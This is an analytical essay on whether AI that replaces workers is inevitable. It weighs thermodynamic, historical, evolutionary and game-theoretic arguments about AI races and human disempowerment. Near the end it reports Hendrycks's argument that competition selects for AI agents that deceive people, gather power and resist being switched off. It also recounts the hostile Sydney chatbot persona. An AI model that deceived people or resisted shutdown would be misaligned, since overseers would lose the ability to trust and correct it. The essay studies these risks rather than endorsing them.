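Barnett's objection also applies to the claim he and his colleagues published a year later. If the objection is right, the end state they predict also needs to be supported by a theory and repeated observations.

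### The thermodynamic argument for acceleration

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) believe that physics supplies the missing law. The movement's founders, who write as Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of *dissipative adaptation*, which they take to show that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. Life does this, intelligence helps life do it, and they regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that does it on a larger scale. They conclude that thermodynamics is biased towards larger and smarter civilizations, and that people should speed the process up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), an essay by a sympathetic critic, takes this to mean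 that superhuman AI is "a thermodynamic inevitability".

England's actual result is narrower. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a large number of particles in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature while an outside force does work on them. They build on an earlier theorem that the more heat a process releases, the less likely its exact reverse becomes. For example, billiard balls on a frictionless table could retrace their paths exactly, but with friction, the cloth would have to give back the heat it had absorbed, which is extremely unlikely.

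From this they derive a formula for comparing two outcomes, A and B, that could follow from the same start:

> ln[*P*(A) ÷ *P*(B)] = ΔS + ΔR + ΔH − ΔF

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. S is the logarithm of the number of molecular arrangements that count as the outcome. R is the logarithm of the probability that the system would go back to its starting state if everything ran in reverse, and it reflects the height of the barriers along the way. H is the average heat released on the way, in units of *kT*, and F corrects for how much that heat varies. If S, R and F are the same for both outcomes, the one that released more heat as it formed is more likely, an effect called dissipative adaptation.

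The other terms are rarely the same. As an invented example, suppose that A releases 10 units more heat than B. That difference alone would make A about 22,000 times as likely as B. But if R is 15 units lower for A, B is about 150 times as likely as A. We need R to know which is more likely, and Perunov and colleagues admit that finding it requires knowing how fast every possible change happens. They write that one might as well simulate all the particles and watch. They can simplify the formula by counting only the likely paths, but it still includes R.

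The result also concerns how a state formed, not what it will do next. According to the summary in *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021), the most likely and most lasting states tend to have a history of absorbing unusually large amounts of work, but they need not go on absorbing it. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes a simulation of simple chemistry by England and two colleagues in which the final states absorbed less work than the earlier ones. England warned in 2015 that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", as when an opera singer's voice shatters a glass and the pieces stop resonating.

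The LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds no error in England's derivation but objects to applying it to the whole universe. The formula requires an outside source of work, and as far as we know the universe has none. The post also compares Earth with Mercury, which is smaller but closer to the Sun and so receives roughly the same total sunlight. Both planets turn that sunlight into heat, but only Earth has life. And if the universe favored whatever produces the most entropy, it would favor black holes, because throwing food into a black hole produces far more entropy than a colony of bacteria could by eating it and multiplying.

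A commenter replied that critics can always pick systems in which the formula doesn't favor life, and that the right question is whether it does in any system. Such systems may well exist, but finding a pond where chemistry favors complex structures would not show what a civilization will do with AI.

Even if the formula did apply to societies, it couldn't distinguish between the outcomes people disagree about. A data center that uses a gigawatt gives off the same amount of heat whether its AI systems have replaced their human colleagues or assist them, and whether elected humans control the building or nobody does. The essay from the Foundation for American Innovation makes the similar point that many different outcomes may be consistent with physics, some of them much better for humans than others.

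The essay also rejects the step from what the universe tends to do to what people ought to do. According to Masrani, Popper came to see the core of Marxism as a prophecy combined with a moral law, "Help to bring about the inevitable!", and said he had been caught in this trap for a time in his youth. A reader of the e/acc founders' notes objected with the example of a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the will of the universe is for her body to decay and feed other living things.

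## Check whether different histories reach the same technology

The accelerationists look for inevitability in physics. Barnett and colleagues look for it in history, which at least offers cases to count. They claim that people will end up with much the same technologies, "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone chooses now, and that AI able to do virtually every job is one of those technologies. Their argument has five steps:

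1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this web of dependencies the tech tree, and say that people discover it and don't design it.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium with electricity. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's lawyers filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876.
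3. Societies without any contact invent similar things. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, street grids, bureaucracies and the concept of zero.
4. Bans fail when a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. Smugglers took British machine designs abroad in the early 19th century despite an export ban, and strong encryption spread in the 1990s despite American restrictions.
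5. AI that replaces workers has this kind of advantage over AI that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

The first four steps are about technology in general, so we can check them against the past. The fifth is a forecast.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a weaker claim, the *technological completion conjecture*. It holds that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. It doesn't specify when, in what order, or by what method they will obtain these capabilities. If machines could in principle do all human work, the conjecture implies that somebody will one day be able to build them, but not that employers will use them for everything.

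Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes strong technological determinism, in which technology follows its own logic and determines how society changes, from a weak version, in which society also influences technology, but less than technical momentum does. Barnett and colleagues are close to the strong version, as was the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who said in 1983 that runaway technological progress was inevitable. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that Vinge thought the process leading to it was unpredictable but also "not important". They report that Bostrom was more careful and made a similar prediction only on the conditions that current trends continue and that superintelligence is possible at all, both of which he thought likely but not guaranteed.

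### Counting multiple discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know them in advance. That makes it hard to name an inevitable invention before it exists.

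The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries seem to become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The need for attention leaves some room for choice, because governments and funders influence what researchers work on.

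Merton also argued that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person ever made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished that other scientists later made again. Cavendish found what we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm rediscovered it and published it in 1827, 46 years later. Merton's hypothesis is hard to test, because if nobody ever repeats a discovery, he can say that somebody would have done so if the first person hadn't published.

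How many repeats would chance alone produce? Suppose that the number of people who make each possible discovery varies at random around an average of one. The chance that exactly *k* people make it is then e^(−1) ÷ *k*!, which is called a Poisson distribution. By 1961 Merton had collected 261 multiple discoveries, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared them with this distribution in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963):

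| People who made the discovery | Expected per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 14 |

The fit is good except in the last row. But if discovery works this way, people miss more than a third of the discoveries possible at a given time, so "inevitable" describes them poorly. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the chance explanation further in *Creativity in Science* (2004). He treats chance as the primary cause of discovery, and according to his publisher, Cambridge University Press, logic, genius and the spirit of the age mainly help or constrain it.

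The table also implies that about 42% of the discoveries people do make should be multiples. Lists of famous examples can't test this, because nobody compiled them by going through all discoveries. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that counted more systematically and found far fewer multiples. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project, which suggests about 2.5% per completed project if the average project was half finished. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before they publish, so two researchers could check how often separate teams had worked on the same protein. This had happened for 2.9% of proteins. In US patents the rate was about 0.02%, even if all 1,329 disputes between 1998 and 2014 over who invented something first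 were real cases of independent invention.

These rates understate how replaceable discoverers are, since rivals usually give up once they hear that someone else has succeeded. New Things Under the Sun therefore estimates how long a discovery would be delayed if its original discoverer had missed it. If the chance that someone else makes a typical research paper's discovery is 2–3% a year and stays constant, the chance that nobody makes it within twenty years is 0.98²⁰ to 0.97²⁰, or about 67% to 54%, so other researchers are not a reliable backup.

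Independent discovery seems to be much more common for ideas that people already know will be important, such as AI that can do anybody's job, than for the typical research paper, because more people look for them. If each of fifty independent groups has a 2% chance of success each year, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds in the first year, and a more than 99% chance that at least one does within five years. The case for inevitability is therefore much stronger for a capability that many people want than for technology in general.

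Barnett and colleagues also argue that the wait is short once an invention becomes possible. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 only became available around 2020, and point out that OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. But they started with an invention that exists and looked back for when it became possible. If they had started with the prerequisites, they would have found some long waits too. People had wheels and suitcases long before Bernard Sadow patented a suitcase on wheels in 1972.

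### How independent were the inventors?

The calculation with fifty groups assumes that one group's failure doesn't make another's more likely. If every group uses the same method and it can't work, the chance of success is zero however many groups there are. Today's AI companies read the same papers, hire each other's staff and buy many of the same chips. If an accident stops one company, another can still succeed, but they are likely to make the same mistakes.

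The same problem affects the historical cases. Hall and Héroult didn't know of each other's work, but both needed the cheap electricity that dynamos had recently made available, and Hall's chemistry teacher had studied in Germany. Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire. Merton himself wrote that scientists far apart respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". These cases are good evidence that 19th-century science didn't depend on any one person, but weak evidence about what would have happened without it.

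Isolated civilizations are a better test, but there are very few of them. Zero, for example, reached Spain from India through Arabic mathematics. Civilizations across the Old World borrowed from one another, so comparing the Spanish with the Aztecs comes close to comparing just two cases, the eastern and western hemispheres.

The hemispheres differed in ways that matter for the claim. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago doubts this, because they could have built wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs. The order of inventions differed too. The Maya had writing, zero and an accurate calendar without carts or iron tools, while in Eurasia carts came thousands of years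 before zero. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it appeared in Mesoamerica. Drago adds that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state, although the state is also on Barnett and colleagues' list of things that civilizations arrive at independently.

Many places got the state and the wheel from foreigners. Barnett and colleagues could reply that a few thousand years make little difference in the long run, and that both reached everyone eventually. But when foreigners bring a technology, its arrival is evidence that useful technology spreads, not that every society would have invented it.

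Modern science has twice partly split into separate communities. After the First World War broke out in 1914, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85%. New Things Under the Sun describes an analysis of paper titles, which found that the two sides' topics drifted further apart with each year of the war. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians specialized in different subjects. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when, around the end of that separation, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that the Soviets had done a lot of work on such problems. It is less clear that the split made either side much less productive. When it ended, the total number of papers by American mathematicians and the number of citations to them barely changed. Two communities can apparently learn quite different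 things and be about equally productive.

### Keyboards and urns

If there are several ways to solve a problem, chance may decide which one people keep. A process is *path dependent* if early, possibly small events change where it ends. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1985. Typewriter makers adopted the layout in the 1870s. Typists learned it because offices had the machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. Almost nobody switched to the supposedly faster layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936. David cited a US Navy test in which the typists' added speed covered the cost of retraining them within ten days.

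Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the superiority of Dvorak's keyboard was a myth. The Navy test was badly designed, and Dvorak himself may have run it. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists retrained on his keyboard took about a month to regain their old speed, then improved less than QWERTY typists given the same extra practice. If QWERTY is about as good as its rivals, the story no longer shows that markets get stuck with bad technology. But it still shows that history can determine which of several similarly good technologies people adopt, and a forecaster in 1860 could not have predicted the layout.

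The mathematician George Pólya described a precise model of this. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same color, and repeats this many times.

The chance of drawing red three times in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is 1/4. The chance of drawing red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The two other orders with one blue ball have the same chance, so the total chance of drawing two reds and a blue is also 1/4. By symmetry, the chance is 1/4 for two blues and a red, and for three blues. In general, after *n* draws, each of the *n* + 1 possible numbers of red balls in the urn is equally likely.

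Within a single run, however, the share of red balls soon settles. If red has 75% of the balls after ten draws, its final share could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. If it has 70% after a thousand draws, its final share will probably be within three points of that. Someone who watched only one run might conclude that red was bound to end up at 70%, when in another run it could just as well end up at 20%. We are in a similar position with the history of technology, because we have seen only one run of most of it.

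With a small change in the rules, every run approaches the same shares. If each draw adds a ball of the *other* color, the shares approach 50%. If drawing red adds two red balls, while drawing blue still adds only one blue ball, red's share approaches 100%, no matter how many of the early draws were blue. By the time the urn holds ten thousand balls, typically about 1% of them are blue.

This last urn is the best model of Barnett and colleagues' claim. They agree that AI tools that assist workers are more useful today, but they expect replacement to win because it has a lasting advantage. But the size of that advantage matters. If drawing red adds only 10% more balls on average than drawing blue, blue still leads in roughly three runs out of ten when the urn reaches ten thousand balls.

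The economist W. Brian Arthur applied this kind of reasoning to markets in 1989. Each new user can make a technology more attractive to the next user, through lower prices, better designs or more people who know how to use it. Early luck can then give one technology a lead that its rivals can't overcome, even if one of them would have become better with as much use.

Drago hopes this can happen with AI that assists people. He argues that because there are far more individual workers than companies, firms selling tools to workers would get feedback faster and improve their products sooner, much as solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. He also thinks the opportunity may not last, because once enough people have lost their jobs, they can no longer afford the tools that would have kept them competitive. He gives a reason to think the head start matters, but he doesn't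 estimate the advantage it would have to overcome. As long as a human has to check or approve each step, the human will limit how fast the work can go, as in Barnett and colleagues' example of the cleaner.

In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that science gets stuck. Researchers improve the theories they were trained in, reviewers prefer familiar methods, and a better theory that would require starting again may never get a chance. But one of his examples can be read as two countries reaching the same theory by different routes. In 1894, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a theory of how wings produce lift. Mathematicians at Cambridge dismissed it, while German engineers developed a similar one. The British accepted the German theory after a delay of some decades, because it helped people design aircraft.

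One critic of Barnett and colleagues argues that history is too sensitive to small events for inventions to converge, and that over many inventions the differences must add up. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Differences do add up in Pólya's original urn, but they fade in the lopsided one, so the argument doesn't work unless he also shows that no technology has a lasting advantage. Petrov's decision is also relevant because a nuclear war could have ended technological development, which is the exception that Bostrom's conjecture allows for.

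### Rerunning evolution

Barnett and colleagues compare technology with evolution, where octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago answers that humans have two eyes and spiders have eight. Both are right, because animals with very different histories evolved the ability to see, but not the same eye. Insects see through hundreds or thousands of tiny lenses. Even the octopus eye differs from ours. Its nerve fibres run behind the retina, so it has no blind spot.

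Besides comparing animals, biologists can run evolution several times. In 1988 Richard Lenski put genetically almost identical *E. coli* bacteria into twelve flasks with a little sugar. Every day since then, he or his colleagues have moved 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it multiplies a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample so they can revive the ancestors later.

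All twelve populations changed in much the same way. The bacteria evolved larger cells, and after 20,000 generations they grew on average about 70% faster than their ancestor. But the flasks also contained citrate, a second food that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved the ability to use it. Around generation 31,500, one did, and that population became several times larger. The other eleven have since passed 70,000 generations without gaining the ability.

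Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) tested whether this population had simply been lucky or whether its earlier history had prepared it. They thawed bacteria from different points in its past and let them evolve again. In their first set of replays, 4 of 72 populations gained the ability to eat citrate, and all four started from bacteria frozen after generation 30,000. Across all their experiments, they tested about 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor and 9 trillion from the first 15,000 generations, and none gained the ability. They concluded that some mutation before generation 20,000 had made the later one possible. The earlier mutation didn't by itself let the bacteria eat citrate, so an observer at the time would have had no reason to think it important.

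A very useful ability therefore evolved in only one history out of twelve, even though citrate was available in all of them. But in 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues reported that when they grew *E. coli* with citrate as almost the only food, the bacteria evolved the ability repeatedly, often within a hundred generations. In Lenski's flasks, a slight ability to eat citrate helped little while there was still sugar to eat. Different histories reached the same result when the first small step brought a large benefit.

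Technology resembles the second experiment more than the first, because people look for useful inventions deliberately and investors pay for partial success. Companies already pay for AI that does only some of a worker's tasks, so full automation is more likely to appear in many histories than an invention that is worthless until the last piece is in place.

### Bans, cloning and nuclear power

The obvious objection to Barnett and colleagues is that people have refused some technologies. Nobody is known to have cloned a human, and the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and oil could replace it. They add that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. They say the real test is technologies that do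 something nothing else can, such as nuclear weapons.

These explanations are plausible, but Drago notices that the claim has narrowed. At first, it was that technologies appear almost spontaneously when the conditions are right, but later it covers only technologies with a decisive advantage. He argues that the claim can't be wrong if any technology people give up is counted as not decisive because they gave it up. A fair test would be to ask engineers and economists to rate a long list of past technologies by the advantage they offered, using only what people knew at the time, and then check whether governments managed to stop the highly rated ones. Neither side has done this, and choosing encryption and smuggled machines for one list and cloning for the other doesn't settle the question.

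The bans that failed also lasted longer than one might expect. China kept the secret of silk-making from the West for centuries, even though silk was enormously profitable, until monks smuggled silkworm eggs to Constantinople in the sixth century. Barnett and colleagues would rightly call this a delay, but if a ban on AI that replaces workers held for just one generation, somebody who is forty today could finish their career under it.

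Nuclear power also shows that people can use a technology to very different extents even when it is available everywhere, which the argument leaves out. Jedlička reports the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. France gets around two thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while neighboring Germany, which has similar incomes and access to the same science, closed its last ones in 2023.

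Another critic objects that all these cases come from a world that coordinated poorly. He argues that humanity has become better at coordinating over time, and that a civilization able to act deliberately could also choose which technologies to build. Past failures are weaker evidence about such a civilization, but we don't yet have one, and whether rivals can hold back together depends on how they compete.

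### Barnett's own objection

Barnett's own claim has to meet the standard he set in 2024, when he doubted that AGI leads to a predictable equilibrium.

The prediction that somebody will eventually build AI able to do almost any job comes closest to holding across different histories. When many people want the same thing, they often discover it independently, and partial success is rewarded along the way. This evidence is weaker than what a chemist can get from experiments, but it doesn't depend on which company succeeds.

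The part about what happens afterwards has much less support, as Barnett has acknowledged. In an article from earlier in 2025, which Drago quotes, he gave about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below what people need to survive within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. He called the consequences of AGI for human welfare "highly speculative" and wrote that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. Somebody who gives these probabilities doesn't think the technology determines how people will live. The same technology could leave them rich or destitute, depending on who owns it and what governments do.

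The claim that employers will actually hand over virtually all work falls between the two. It depends on the pressure that competitors put on one another. Multiple discovery can't support it, because the claim is about what people do with a technology after they have it.

### What can differ between histories

A claim like Bostrom's is therefore more plausible than one like Mechanize's. If a capability is possible and many people keep looking for it, somebody will probably find it in most histories. Barnett and colleagues' further claim, that discoveries would come in the same order and in the same way, is much more doubtful.

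The order of inventions can change because many of them don't depend on each other. Drago points out that defences against cyberattacks don't have to come after the attacks, just as nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Governments that subsidized solar panels when they were expensive helped make them cheap earlier. For AI, the most important question about order is whether people learn to choose an AI's goals reliably before or after they build AI that can do most jobs. Both orders are possible, and they would lead to very different worlds.

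The date when a technology is invented can vary by far more than a human lifetime, as it did for writing in Mesoamerica, but it probably varies less when thousands of well-funded researchers are working on the problem.

The form of a technology may depend on accidents. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, and the chips turned out to be very good at the arithmetic of neural networks. If people had wanted something else from their home computers, researchers might have built AI on different methods, with different strengths and dangers.

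Who owns a technology can depend on even smaller differences. On 14 February 1876, the patent office recorded Bell's telephone application fifth and Gray's filing thirty-ninth. Bell got the patent, though the world would have had the telephone either way.

Keller, who replied to Barnett and colleagues in *Water Above the Ocean*, calls himself a technodeterminist but still thinks such differences matter. In response to their image of a stream that must reach the valley floor, he points out that a lot of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, some of it frozen for more than a million years. His best example is the British Empire. He argues that it was too expensive to last, so the United States, Canada and India were all going to become independent. But Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

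## Check whether competition forces the outcome

Nobody has to use a technology just because it exists. The usual argument is that employers and governments will hand their work to AI anyway because they would otherwise lose to rivals that did. On this view, competition would remove first caution and then human control, even if every company preferred to be careful and every government preferred to keep its officials in charge.

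Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The end state in this argument is what game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Hila (2026) points out in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that when a game has several equilibria, the definition doesn't help predict which one people will reach.

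### A game with two developers

Suppose two AI developers each choose between caution and racing. These invented numbers are what you get if you are one of them:

| | The other is cautious | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| You are cautious | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 1 |

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or be cautious. Each gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had been cautious. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to race. Promises to be cautious don't help, because each developer would still gain by breaking them.

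Now suppose that a developer who races alone also loses 2 points, perhaps through fines or lost customers. A lone racer then gets 2, less than the 3 each developer gets when both are cautious, so mutual caution becomes a second equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a developer who switched to caution alone would drop from 1 to 0. A developer who thinks the other will be cautious with probability *p* can expect 3*p* from caution and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so caution is better if *p* is above 50%.

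If the loss is *L* points instead of 2, caution is better when *p* is above 1/*L*. With a loss of 1.25, you would need to be 80% sure that the other developer will be cautious, and with a loss of 4, only 25% sure. With a loss below 1, racing is better whatever *p* is. If each developer also lost more than 1 point when both raced, both would choose caution whatever they expected of each other. So depending on the payoffs, two equally selfish developers may be certain to race, certain to be cautious, or able to end up doing either. Anyone who predicts a race has to defend a claim about the payoffs as well as show that the developers are rivals.

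### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution rival teams would keep in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams, so when *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

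Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. It stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

> *s* × *e* ÷ μ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

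If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which means an 80% chance. If enmity (*e*) is only 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and there is no disaster.

Knowledge changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes risks when the second team is close behind. For μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

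| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

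Several of the model's assumptions favor racing. Teams choose once, cannot make agreements, and never consider a disaster worse than losing to their most hated rival. Every team always wants to win, yet the chance of disaster in these examples still ranges from 0 to 80%.

### When everyone shares the disaster

Human extinction would be much worse for a developer than losing a race, but the risk of extinction deters developers from racing only if holding back would make extinction less likely.

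In the race modeled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms every player, whoever causes it. This harm therefore cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting a rival move first, so even an enormous catastrophe does not deter players from moving first. For example, if a rival is about to launch an equally dangerous system, a player who waits protects nobody and loses the prize.

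*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion because in its model a pause does reduce the danger. Two states each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be, how far one state is ahead, and how much the winner gains over the loser. Either both states race, both pause, the leader pauses while the other tries to catch up, or racing together and pausing together are both stable and the outcome depends on trust, as in the second version of the game above. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier to sustain, because neither state can be sure that racing would succeed.

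Some of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but they concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. They expect that room to grow because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which are weak predictors of what the American or Chinese government would do.

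*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. Racing is the only such equilibrium if the danger is low, and pacing (holding development back to let safety catch up) is the only one if the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria.

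Their formulas show how dangerous racing must be before slowing down is more profitable. Suppose that each firm's profit grows by 20% a year if both race, but by 10% if both keep to the pace of safety research, which moves at half their top speed. Slowing down together is then more profitable than racing only if racing brings a risk of disaster of more than about 10% a year. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a risk that everyone else would find unacceptable may not be enough to slow them down.

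Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more knowledge usually made the outcome worse. Teams in that model could not respond to each other's moves, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, which makes cheating less attractive.

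Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants, who chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk to affect their choices, but found neither effect.

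The odds that a player chose Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so, and players who had fallen behind took more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before relying on the patterns. The experiment also left out the shared catastrophe, since each player's risk was private. But the results suggest that people pay more attention to their rivals than to the danger.

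### Losing control without a takeover

These models only cover events up to the point when somebody builds the AI. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with what competition does as AI spreads through ordinary life, even if every system does what its users ask. They argue that institutions serve people because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because institutions need their work. AI would remove that need, which would also weaken the influence people have through votes, strikes and purchases.

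About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so firms need people both to make things and to buy them. But a firm whose staff check every decision is slower than one that lets AI decide, and copying a trained AI costs only the computing power. People also stop training for careers they expect to disappear, so employers need AI even sooner. As wages shrink, firms have less reason to produce what people want. People might still grow richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

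Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems create and spread much of culture, a harmful belief could survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, the conversations became training data for later models, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

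Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that are funded by oil and so depend less on their citizens' consent. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would depend on that consent even less.

They also doubt that these institutions would correct each other. If a government supports people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on it just as it stops depending on them.

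One objection is that people could lose their work and still keep control. They could own shares in the AI companies, live on dividends and pensions, and keep voting. But property and votes are only worth something while those who control the police and the army respect them, so the argument depends mainly on what happens to the state. Norway is a counterexample, since it has lived partly on oil for half a century and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. This suggests that people who secure their rights before they lose their economic importance may keep those rights, though Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army.

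A human can also stay in charge despite competition if a rule binds every competitor. Airlines compete, but large passenger jets still fly with two pilots because regulators require it of every airline, so no airline can gain by dropping a pilot. Rival states have no regulator above them, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more convincing about armies than about banks.

### Natural selection among AI systems

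In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will also shape the AI systems themselves. He thinks we can predict some traits of future AI without knowing how it will work, just as people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity. He expects AIs to meet the conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals vary, that their traits are inherited, and that those traits affect how many copies they leave.

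He imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it tends to make more money, and other companies copy it. Over many rounds, this favors AIs that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off. Careful developers can't prevent this by building kinder AIs, because less careful developers will build AIs that outcompete the kinder ones.

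Even a modest advantage is enough for unscrupulous agents to dominate if it lasts. If the ratio of unscrupulous to scrupulous agents grows by 10% each generation, the unscrupulous share rises from 1% to 99% in about 96 generations. Hendrycks notes that several generations of AI could pass within minutes.

But if regulators and customers catch and withdraw 15% of the unscrupulous agents each generation, the ratio of unscrupulous to other agents is multiplied by 1.10 × 0.85, or 0.935. The unscrupulous agents then die out. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore also requires that people coordinate too weakly to change which agents have the advantage.

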